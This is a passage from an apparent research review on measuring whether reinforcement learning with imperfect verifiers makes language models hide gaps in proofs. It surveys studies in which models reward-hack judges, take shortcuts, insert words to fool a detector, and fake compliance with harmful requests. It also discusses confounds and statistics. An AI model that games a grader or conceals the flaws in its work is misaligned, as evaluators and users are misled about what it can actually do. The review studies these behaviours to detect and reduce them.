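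Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known weaknesses. In each run, answers earned a bonus for one feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise of their own quality. The model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of feature and task. Exploitation began between training steps 68 and 478 and then usually spread quickly. It never appeared in the other two combinations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rewarded feature being rare in those tasks.

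Exploitation began sooner for features that appeared more often in good answers. On one task, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation of it began at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. The same could happen with stock phrases that appear in many correct proofs.

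This may also explain why exploitation grew in these studies but not in Zhang's. A wrong program passes weak tests because of a mistake specific to one task, so reinforcing that program does little to help the model on another task. But a wording that persuades a judge can work on thousands of prompts, so once training has reinforced it on one problem, the model can use it on the next. Written proofs graded by a language model are more like the rubric studies in this respect. Differences in model size and answer length could also matter, and no one has compared these explanations directly.

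Some researchers describe this kind of growth as creation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and concludes that imperfect rewards "actively create new failures", because reward hacking was especially common where the reinforcement-trained model earned more reward than the supervised one. This shows that training caused failures on those questions, but showing that the type of failure was new would require many samples from the supervised model on the same questions.

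### What selection leaves for training pressure to explain

The two controls give the most information when a researcher uses both with the verifier from training.

| Many samples from the earlier checkpoint | Best-of-n with the same verifier | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw present | Rises to about the trained rate | Selection is enough to explain the rise |
| Flaw present | Rises, but by less than training | Selection explains part of it, and perhaps all of it when repeated over many steps |
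| Flaw present | Does not rise | The verifier doesn't favour the flaw, so another part of training is a better explanation |
| Flaw not found | Cannot rise | Creation, or a starting rate too low to detect |

Even if reinforcement learning only selects a flaw the base model already had, training pressure still explains how frequent the flaw became. If a model hid a gap in 5 per cent of its proofs before training and 42 per cent afterwards, the increase would matter to readers wherever the model learned the wording. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two versions of a model rarely cheated on coding tasks before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded cheating raised their cheating rates to 52 and 13 per cent on one test, compared with 0.5 and 6.4 per cent after ordinary coding training.

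Selection can't explain the form of the flaw. If a supervised model already writes "by a standard argument" where it has no argument, it learned the phrase from pretraining or from the examples it was trained to imitate.

Separating the form a flaw takes from how often it occurs also helps predict what a repair will do. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected one of the seeded flaws, but the model still learned to exploit the judge every time. In the two runs where they rejected the flaw that had previously spread first, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. If hidden gaps behave the same way, removing one stock phrase from a model's training examples would change how it words the gaps more than how often it hides them, as long as the grader still accepted other ways of hiding them.

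## What else differs between the checkpoints?

A flaw that appears in samples from the earlier checkpoint predates reinforcement learning. If it is more common in the later checkpoint, the verifier isn't necessarily the cause, because the two checkpoints usually differ in several other ways. They may have answered different prompts, learned from different authors and failed on different problems. Some of these differences exaggerate a rise in concealed flaws and others hide one, so researchers can't account for them just by being less confident in the result.

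### The prompt

Base models work best with a prompt that resembles a document, often with a few solved examples at the top. Finished models are trained with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If an evaluator gives each model the format that suits it, the prompts differ as well as the weights.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *The Alignment Paradox*, using 22,267 trivia questions. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95 under the model that wrote them. The base models received an instruction and two solved questions. The tuned models answered once with their chat template and once with a prompt containing only the question and a cue for the answer. The last column below gives the share of the rise in confident errors that remained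 without the template.

| Model family | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare prompt | Rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Even without the template, the tuned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the template can't explain the whole increase. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights explain most of it. Their counts support a weaker claim, since removing the template eliminated most of the additional errors in two of the three families.

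Another flaw in the test is that no base model received exactly the same prompt as a tuned model. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but it lacks the instruction and the two examples that the base model's prompt includes.

The counts also differ between the study's tables. In its main comparison, the Mistral models made 97 confident errors before tuning and 1,366 after, and accuracy fell from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent. In the breakdown that matches the counts above, accuracy rose on both sets of questions. Confident errors increased greatly in both tables, but it is uncertain by how much, and whether tuning made the model better or worse at trivia.

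The study covers short facts rather than proofs, and a reader can't see token probabilities. A model could write "clearly" with low probability or admit a gap with high probability. The study is more useful here as a design to improve on than as evidence about bluffing.

Worked proofs in the prompt could bias the comparison in either direction. Polished textbook proofs could lead a base model to copy their tone, which would raise its rate of concealed flaws and hide a rise after reinforcement training. An example that openly leaves a lemma unproved would lower the base model's rate and exaggerate the rise. The best control is to test every checkpoint with every prompt format and at least two sets of examples, and to report how much the difference between checkpoints varies across them.

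Giving every checkpoint the same option to admit failure can still distort the comparison. When Huang and colleagues told a tuned LLaMA model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, its confident errors fell by only 5.6 per cent, and it kept only 65.2 per cent of its correct answers. If such an instruction makes one checkpoint cautious on every problem but has no effect on another, it creates a difference between them.

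### Pretraining that includes other models' reasoning

Mid-training often adds worked solutions and reasoning traces from models that have been through reinforcement learning, as it did for Olmo 3, so a "base model" may not have learned only from text by people. If those traces contain unacknowledged gaps, the base model learns to write proofs with such gaps. Its concealed-flaw rate is then higher than it would be after ordinary pretraining, and the comparison understates how much reinforcement learning raises the rate.

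Reaper-1, a small model that writes formal proofs in Lean, shows how mixed the training data behind such a starting point can be. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, continued pretraining a Qwen3 base model on Lean code and informal mathematics, including the data for DeepSeek-Prover, an earlier prover whose developers relied on large-scale synthetic data. Some patterns in the resulting checkpoint's proofs may therefore come from another prover, even though the checkpoint has had no supervised or reinforcement training.

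Researchers can check for this by testing a checkpoint from before mid-training as well as the base model. This is possible when developers release every stage, as the Olmo team does. But the earlier checkpoint may be too weak to write a whole proof, in which case a low rate of concealment would mean little. A stronger test would repeat the mid-training with the model-written reasoning replaced by the same amount of human-written mathematics.

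Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is harder to interpret. A model that remembers a full solution writes a correct proof, so that problem isn't counted among its failures. A model that remembers only part of a solution may reproduce the opening and the conclusion with nothing sound in between. Graders would class this as a hidden gap, but it comes from memorization rather than the reward. If the problem leaked into the pretraining data, such gaps raise the pretrained checkpoint's rate of hidden gaps and hide an increase caused by the reward. A leak only into later training data can instead create an increase that the reward didn't cause.

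Qu and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks when they trained QED-Nano by excluding every problem from 2025 competitions and searching their data for text similar to the two proof benchmarks. Wang and colleagues filtered out text that shared a run of ten tokens with a benchmark. Neither team could clean the pretraining text of the Qwen models they started from. Matching by wording can also miss translated or reworded problems.

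New problems are a better safeguard. Evaluators can combine older problems with unpublished ones of similar difficulty, written after the developers collected the training data for every checkpoint. If the base model conceals more flaws on the older problems, memory is probably part of the explanation.

### Examples written by reinforcement-trained models

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on another model's habits more directly. Developers often train on answers from a stronger model, the teacher, which has usually been through reinforcement learning. Flaws that the teacher's rewards encouraged may then appear in the supervised model before it undergoes any reinforcement learning.

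Suppose a model conceals 35 per cent of its flaws after supervised fine-tuning on another model's proofs, and 40 per cent after reinforcement learning. If it had learned from proofs by people instead, the supervised figure would have been 15 per cent. The before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 5 points, but the choice of teacher had already added 20. The 5-point rise can still correctly measure how much the model's own reinforcement learning increased concealment, but it underestimates the total contribution of rewards, including those used in its teacher's training.

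QED-Nano has this problem because its supervised examples came from DeepSeekMath-V2. For the full set of 7,500 proofs, Qu and colleagues checked only for a completed reasoning trace and an explicit proof section, so a wrong proof with a hidden gap would pass as easily as a sound one. They deliberately kept incorrect proofs because they thought these might still teach the model something about writing proofs.

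A student model can also learn to conceal flaws from a teacher that doesn't conceal them. DeepSeekMath-V2 has about 170 times as many weights as QED-Nano. When the larger model writes "by a standard argument", it may well be able to supply the argument, but the smaller model can learn the phrase without learning the mathematics behind it. A high rate of concealment in the supervised model therefore doesn't prove that the teacher concealed flaws, let alone that the teacher's rewards taught it to.

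Experts can narrow this down by grading the teacher's proofs of the same problems. If the teacher rarely conceals a flaw and the student often does, the gap in ability between them is the more likely cause. The best control is to train copies of one base model on proofs of the same problems by different authors, such as people, a reinforcement-trained teacher and a teacher with only supervised training. Reaper-1's supervised examples came mainly from existing Lean proofs and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so it probably inherited less at this stage. RL-Zero models have no supervised examples to inherit habits from, but they can still inherit them from mid-training.

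### A better model fails differently

The concealed-flaw rate could rise because the model has improved, even if the verifier put no pressure on it to conceal anything. Many of a weak model's failed proofs will be plainly wrong or beside the point, so it has little opportunity to hide a single gap. A stronger model may prove everything except the hardest lemma, which leaves one gap that it can admit or hide. Weak models aren't always more candid, though. In the few comments that compare QED-Nano with its starting model on the same problems, the starting model was the one that overclaimed.

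Improvement also changes which problems are left unsolved. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 50 easy and 50 hard problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy problems | 40, of which 4 conceal the flaw | 10, of which 1 conceals the flaw |
| Failures on hard problems | 50, of which 20 conceal the flaw | 40, of which 16 conceal the flaw |
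| Concealed-flaw rate | 27% (24 of 90) | 34% (17 of 50) |

The model conceals 10 per cent of its flaws on easy problems and 40 per cent on hard ones, both before and after training. The overall rate rises by 7 points only because most of the failures on easy problems have disappeared. Weighting easy and hard problems equally gives an average of 25 per cent at both checkpoints.

#### Pairing on the same problems

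Wang and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing checkpoints on the same theorems. The model, Reaper-1, proposes one proof step at a time, a search program tries the proposed steps, and Lean checks them. On 244 competition-style problems, the supervised model solved 152, the checkpoint after the fourth stage of reinforcement learning solved 191, and the one after the fifth solved 195. To study how the proofs had changed, Wang and colleagues used only the 151 problems that all three checkpoints had solved.

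| On the 151 shared problems | Supervised | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median steps per proof | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Median characters per step | 19 | 23 | 66 |

If the averages had covered everything each model solved, the later checkpoints' figures would have included some 40 theorems that the supervised model never proved. The choice of problems clearly affects even the comparison between the last two checkpoints. Mean proof length fell by 6 steps on the 151 shared problems but by 11.9 on the 191 that both of these checkpoints solved. These figures imply that the proofs of the other 40 theorems became about 34 steps shorter on average.

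Pairing also makes better use of the data. Compared with the supervised model, the fourth stage gained 40 problems and lost one. If gains and losses had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 100 billion. This calculation, McNemar's test, ignores the problems on which the checkpoints agree, because they don't show which checkpoint is better.

#### Pairing on failures

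Lean verified all of these proofs, so there were no concealed gaps to count. Evaluators studying concealment need to select wrong proofs instead, because the concealed-flaw rate covers only those. If they paired problems that every checkpoint had solved, they would discard the wrong proofs.

Comparing checkpoints only on problems they all fail restricts the comparison to the hardest problems, so the result may not hold for easier ones. With a single attempt per problem, luck also affects which problems are included. Evaluators can reduce both effects by sampling many attempts from each checkpoint, calculating each checkpoint's concealed-flaw rate on every problem that both fail at least a few times, and averaging those rates with equal weight for each problem.

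Two proofs that fail on the same problem may differ greatly, since one may stop making sense in its second line while the other lacks only a single bound near the end. Graders could use a rubric's milestones to compare only proofs that got equally far. A more direct control would give each checkpoint the same proof with one difficult step removed and ask it to complete the argument. Every checkpoint would then face the same gap, even if it couldn't have reached that point itself, and graders could record whether it proved the step, acknowledged that it couldn't, or concealed the gap. Completing someone else's proof is an unusual task, so a model might word its answer differently than it would its own proofs.

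As models improve, shared failures will become scarce, and measures that rely on catching reasoning errors will become less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had models make binary predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. They then measured how much each explanation helped another model predict the first model's answers to similar cases.

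A test of proofs could also examine skipped steps, even in proofs that contain no false statement, by asking the model to prove a skipped step as a separate problem. If the model nearly always succeeds, it probably left the step out for brevity. If it never succeeds, it claimed more in the proof than it could support.

### Length, cut-off answers and polish

Training often changes answer length for reasons unrelated to the verifier's blind spots. Lambert names length bias among the unexpected difficulties of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A longer proof has more places for errors. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding a gap, a 20-step proof has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 60-step proof has a 45 per cent chance. Longer answers therefore exaggerate a rise in concealed flaws per attempt. They affect the concealed-flaw rate less if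 graders classify only the first flawed step in each wrong proof.

Whether proofs have become longer can also depend on the unit of measurement. During the last stage of Reaper-1's training, the median proof shrank from seven steps to five but grew from 272 to 514 characters, because the model had learned to pack several operations into one step. Training penalized every step equally, however much work Lean did in it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage such packing.

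Packing several deductions into one step can't hide a gap in Lean, because the compiler checks everything inside the step. In ordinary prose, a reader can easily miss a gap in a sentence that combines four deductions. Evaluators should therefore split all proofs into comparable claims, rather than sentences or paragraphs, and report concealed flaws per claim as well as per proof.

Length can distort the measurement itself, too. Huang and colleagues followed another Mistral model through supervised and preference training:

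| Mistral checkpoint | Base | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens in a wrong answer | 3.2 | 12.5 | 40.9 |
| Confident errors | 186 | 13 | 655 |
| Uncertainty about the first token (entropy) | 3.15 | 1.98 | 0.70 |

The supervised model made far fewer confident errors than the base model at a cutoff of 0.95, but more at a cutoff of 0.80. It answered in sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" often had probabilities between 0.70 and 0.85, which pulled the average below the higher cutoff. Its uncertainty about the first token, which doesn't depend on the length of the answer, had fallen by 37 per cent. The lower count at 0.95 therefore doesn't reliably show that supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious. Longer answers don't always lower the count, because the preference-trained model wrote the longest answers and made the most confident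 errors.

#### Unfinished proofs

Cut-off answers also bias the comparison. A proof that stops at the length limit has no closing claim and often ends before the step that would have hidden a gap. Qu and colleagues set a limit of 50,000 tokens, which was enough for 95 per cent of the starting model's answers but not for most of the supervised model's answers early in reinforcement learning.

A supervised model might make 100 failed attempts, of which 60 run out of space and show no concealment. If 12 of the other 40 conceal a flaw, the measured concealment rate is 12 per cent. Later training that only teaches the model to finish within the available space could raise that rate to 30 per cent, the same as among the finished proofs, without any new tendency to conceal.

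Leaving out the unfinished attempts only partly solves the problem, because the finished proofs may be an unusual sample. QED-Nano's supervised version tended to keep writing when its attempt was failing. In the invented example, the rate with no length limit could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the 60 unfinished attempts would have contained a concealed flaw, to 72 per cent, if all of them would have. Evaluators can narrow this range by resuming the unfinished attempts with a much larger length limit.

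#### Flaws in tidy prose

Polished writing mostly biases the comparison the other way, because graders miss more of the flaws. The evaluator who reviewed QED-Nano's proofs also read some by Nomos-1, a 30-billion-parameter model built for the same task, and found that its concise, direct style could read elegantly but made hidden mistakes harder to detect. A short proof can therefore be harder to check than a long one, and adjusting only for length would miss this.

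One remedy is to have a model rewrite every proof in the same plain style before experts look for flaws. But the model might repair a gap or remove the phrase that hid it. Experts should therefore use the rewritten proof only to help locate an invalid step, then confirm the flaw and classify the wording in the original.

### Several kinds of training

A finished model has usually gone through more than one training stage that could encourage confident writing. Huang and colleagues tested all four checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose developers released the model from every stage. Its answers stayed at about three tokens across the checkpoints, so differences in length are not a serious problem for this comparison.

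| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Base | Supervised | Preference-trained | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Wrong answers as a share of confident answers | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

Of the 594 confident errors added between the supervised and final checkpoints, 363 appeared during preference training. A researcher who had only those two checkpoints might attribute all 594 to reinforcement learning. From the base model to the final one, the number of confident errors rose more than 13-fold, but the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, because confident correct answers also became much more common.

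Preference training can produce such an increase without any verifier. Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model this way for several passes over the same data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6 to 43.8 per cent. When they limited how strongly the training could favour one answer over another, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes. The gap between 2,409 and 1,559 is better evidence of a cause than the increase between stages, because the limit was the intended difference between the two runs.

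Testing the checkpoint immediately before reinforcement learning keeps the effects of earlier stages out of the comparison, but it doesn't separate the effects of several objectives used in the same stage. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, the language model that scores general chat may give confident answers higher scores. If that confident tone carries over into Olmo 3's proofs, a researcher could wrongly attribute it to the mathematical verifier.

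The training format can matter as well as the reward. For much of its reinforcement learning, QED-Nano worked in rounds. After each round, a separate, frozen Qwen model summarised the progress, and QED-Nano continued from the summary. If a summary recorded a lemma as proved when it was only sketched, QED-Nano could learn to build on unsupported claims. Qu and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but it would create hidden gaps that a better final grader might not remove.

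Reaper-1's last stage shows why a record of such changes is useful. Partway through, Wang and colleagues began keeping at most two successful proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated cost. In the same batch, the share of proposed steps that Lean accepted rose from about 26 to 31 per cent and stayed near that level. The timing suggests that the new rule caused the increase, although every batch also used different theorems. Nobody could have linked the increase to the rule using only the checkpoints from the beginning and end of the stage.

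To separate the effects of objectives within a stage, developers have to repeat the stage without one of them and substitute the same amount of other training, because otherwise the training would also be shorter. The objectives may interact, so the effect of a mathematical verifier in a mixed run may differ from its effect alone.

### Too few separate models

A comparison can control for everything above and still depend on one unusual model. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* when they asked whether preference training makes models more dishonest. They gave models harmful requests, which the models could refuse, comply with, or pretend to comply with by giving an answer that looked dangerous but was deliberately wrong. Faking compliance is a form of bluff, though its purpose here is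 to avoid helping with something harmful rather than to pass off a failed attempt as a success.

They describe a comparison of six supervised and preference-trained checkpoints, but their data cover five models in both versions, which makes ten.

| Faked compliance | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 8B | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| MiroThinker 14B | 0% | 0% |
| MiroThinker 32B | 7.1% | 4.9% |
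| Tülu 3 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.2% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and Panfilov and colleagues report no evidence that this training consistently increases faking. That description is fair, but the results don't show that the training has no effect. One model's rate rose by more than 7 points and another's fell by about as much. A rough 95 per cent interval for the average change runs from a 7-point fall to a 6-point rise, and a 6-point rise would triple the starting average of 3 per cent.

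Five pairs are also very few for a paired test. If training had no effect, each model would be equally likely to rise or fall, and all five would move in the same direction 6 per cent of the time. A test based only on the direction of change therefore couldn't reach the usual 5 per cent threshold with these models.

Small samples of models can bias a conclusion in either direction. They make a real effect easy to miss, and they can make one model's peculiarity look like a general rule. Grading more proofs from the same models does little about this. If the true effect varies between model families with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

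$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{nK}}$$

where K is the number of families, n is the number of wrong proofs graded from each checkpoint, and s² is the variance that a single pair of proofs contributes. The table assumes that τ is 10 points and that concealed-flaw rates are near 30 per cent.

| Families | Wrong proofs per checkpoint | Wrong proofs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
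| 2 | 200 | 800 | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 200 | 4,000 | 3.5 points |

With only two model families, ten times as much grading barely improves the estimate. Using ten families gives half the error of two families with 2,000 proofs per checkpoint, and requires half as much grading. The assumed variation between families is a guess, but models can differ a lot even within one family. In the same study, with reasoning switched on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 faked compliance 2 per cent of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 19 per cent.

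Models from separate publications can share the same pretrained ancestor. QED-Nano, Reaper-1 and the MiroThinker models all descend from Qwen3. If they all showed the same change after reinforcement learning, something in Qwen's pretraining could have made that change likely. Repeating a run with new random seeds would show how much of the change was due to chance, but testing whether it depends on Qwen's pretraining would require models with different pretraining.

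## How can an experiment isolate the effect of the verifier?

Released checkpoints show how a model wrote proofs before and after reinforcement learning, but not how it would have written them if the same training had used a better verifier. Researchers can find out by training copies of one checkpoint identically except for the verifier. These runs are matched arms, and the difference between their concealed-flaw rates is the effect of the verifier.

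Matched arms share their pretraining, their teacher and their prompt format, so none of these can explain a difference between them. After the first training update, the models write different answers, and one may start writing longer proofs or solving more problems. These differences are also effects of the verifier, so comparing only proofs of equal length could remove part of the effect under study.

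Some experiments described earlier have this design. Zhang trained copies of a model on leaky and hardened test suites, and Wen and colleagues replaced a weak reward with an accurate one. In their lottery, Bottman and Oblomkov kept the initial expected reward the same but removed the check on the evidence.

Keeping everything except the verifier equal can be hard. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a supervised Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. In one arm, a weaker model acted as judge. It read each written solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. Reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. Accuracy reached 77.3 per cent in an arm that used an answer check instead of the judge.

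In another arm, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. But this arm used a quarter of the learning rate, and about half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver, so slower training could partly explain the later decline. The comparison between the judge and the answer check is cleaner, but it measures only final answers and can't show whether the solutions had more hidden gaps.

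### Two checks on the same puzzles

Helff and colleagues compared finished models, as well as matched arms, on their train puzzles. The weak check tests only whether an answer gives every listed train the right direction, and the strong check repeats the test after renaming the trains and cars. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the weak check and fails the strong one. They tested each model once on 1,000 puzzles.

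| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards, according to the study | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed yes | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high, medium and low effort | Presumed yes | 83, 32 and 0 |
| GPT-5 | Presumed yes | 4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | Yes | 0 each |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 0 each |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other OpenAI models | Presumed no | 0 each |

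Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, take shortcuts. The counts don't show that this training reliably produces shortcuts. Two Olmo models trained this way took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 mini took none at low effort. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortcuts counted.

The labels are also uncertain. The study marks all its labels for OpenAI's models as presumed. It states outright that the Ministral models were trained without verifiable rewards, but cites no document from their developer, Mistral. The Ministral models also had fewer chances to pass the weak check with a shortcut, because only 47 to 61 per cent of their answers had valid syntax. The contrast between families is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

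Olmo 3.1 had the same training setup as Olmo 3 32B but more reinforcement learning. If the two models were equally likely to take shortcuts, the chance of all 13 shortcuts coming from the same model would be about 1 in 4,000. But the extra training also had other effects. Accuracy on the easiest puzzles fell from 99 per cent for Olmo 3 to 81 per cent for Olmo 3.1.

The matched arms give much better evidence. Both started from the preference-trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Think and trained on the puzzles for about 500 steps with the Olmo team's default settings. The weak check determined the reward in one arm and the strong check in the other, and the maximum reward was 10 points in both.

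In the arm trained with the weak check, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the weak check then kept climbing while its score on the strong check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the other arm, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The released Olmo 3 7B, which had ordinary reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem enough to cause them.

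Each arm had only one run, so the experiment can't show how much the 3.5-point gap would vary between runs. The measured effect also depends on when training stops, since there was almost no effect at step 200. A careful reader can see the flaw in a list of train names, so the result concerns wrong work that a verifier accepts, a broader category than concealed gaps.

### One exact verifier and seven faulty ones

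Arunkumar and colleagues could measure damage on a finer scale because a program can work out exactly which reasons matter in their access-control task. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient.

The exact score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set, with recall R, the largest share of any one such set that the explanation cites:

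$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the only minimal sufficient set has three features, and an explanation cites those three and five others. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the score is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only for sufficiency would give the same explanation the maximum score.

The team built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained the same supervised model for 150 steps against each. They measured the exact score in every run but used it for training only in the control arm. The model's exact score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from different random seeds.

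| Verifier used in training | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact control | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Misses irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Misses irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
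| Random noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated program | Lacks one access rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Sometimes misreads the citations | 0.865 |

The decision-only verifier soon gave every answer full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. The outdated program and the coarse categories gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly and did little harm. The language model judge did no measurable harm, though it was tested in only one run.

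At the higher levels of random noise, the true score fell below its starting point and ended about as low as under the sufficiency check. Noise at these levels therefore did more than dilute learning, which is how Arunkumar and colleagues describe its effect, and a fall in true quality is not enough to identify exploitation. In the sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features also rose, from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and the verifier's training score was close to 1. With 30 per cent noise, citations fell slightly and the verifier's score was only 0.456. In proofs, the corresponding sign of exploitation would be more gaps of the kind the grader misses, together with high marks from that grader.

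The team could predict much of this before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured its selection error, or how often it rated the worse one higher, counting a tie as half. The error was 50 per cent for the decision-only verifier, 21 per cent for the sufficiency verifier and 4 per cent for the verifier with the lowest noise level. They also recorded whether each verifier tended to overrate or underrate explanations. A similar test for a proof grader could use pairs of proofs that have the same gap and differ only in whether it is stated or hidden.

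#### The damage was real but its size changed

In the original runs, the true score averaged 0.218 points lower with the sufficiency check than with the exact verifier. The team then rebuilt the experiment in different software and made ten more comparisons. The score was lower with the sufficiency check in all ten, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven.

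They tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of weights updated, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for it. The strength of the starting model did matter in one comparison, where raising a Phi model's initial score from 0.672 to 0.764 increased the shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

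The formula they fitted to the first set of runs also failed to carry over to the new software. It estimates the damage as a constant times the selection error times the share of training steps with a learning signal. For verifiers that overrate explanations, the constant was 1.81 in the original software and 0.565 in the new one. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in 60 per cent of steps, the formula predicts 0.22 points of damage with the first constant and 0.07 with the second. A matched experiment on proofs could likewise find the right direction for the verifier's effect without giving a size that applies to other models.

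An average score can even hide the damage. On real access policies that the models had not trained on, the model that padded its explanations had the highest overall score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. It scored well because it cited nearly every feature, which the overall score happened to favour. Average marks for proofs could similarly hide an increase in concealment.

### Random and systematic errors

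Two graders can both pass a third of all wrong proofs and still have different effects on training. One may pass each wrong proof at random with probability one third, while the other may pass exactly those that contain a certain phrase. A model can learn to use the phrase and get more of its wrong proofs past the second grader, but it can't learn to change the first grader's error rate.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on sums of decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, the two models improved from about 20 to 90 per cent correct. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo 3 learned to fool the language detector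 by inserting repeated English words.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below where it did with the accurate verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained ordinary working, whereas the rewarded "python" answers contained code-like text followed by an invented result.

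The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the true value, and another accepted only those on one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues' rule that wrong answers disappear if the verifier accepts correct ones more often therefore doesn't extend to errors that a model can learn to trigger. Random noise did more harm in Arunkumar's task, perhaps because misreading each of ten features 15 per cent of the time affects about 80 per cent of explanations.

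A phrase such as "by a standard argument" could behave like either word. The reward may only slow further improvement if the model adds the phrase to otherwise sound proofs, but it could make the proofs worse if the model uses the phrase instead of proving the hard step.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the accurate verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy where learning had stalled, but preventing the collapse required using it for half the steps. Even when accuracy recovered, the models usually kept using the rewarded word. Occasional marking by experts could similarly improve a model's proofs without removing its stock phrases.

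### Why the training record isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a developer can't, in general, detect such errors from the training logs without further information about which answers are correct. Suppose that in two cases a model writes the same proofs and the verifier accepts the same ones. In one case every accepted proof is sound, and in the other, half of them have gaps. The rewards and weight updates are identical, so a program that uses only the verifier's judgments can't distinguish the two cases. A person who reads the proofs can find the gaps, but only by using knowledge beyond the verifier's judgments.

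In an extreme example, the paper's digit-replacement task, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers after reinforcement learning, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers had made the verifier's error easy to exploit by including examples of it in supervised training and putting a hint in each prompt that the model could copy. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, accuracy was 95.2 per cent.

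The paper also describes how rewarding correct answers can make wrong ones more common. If sound proofs and proofs with hidden gaps share a style, an update that reinforces the sound proofs may also make hidden gaps more likely. The experiment therefore needs an independent judgment of the proofs, since a rising reward could reflect better mathematics, better concealment or both.

### An experiment on written proofs

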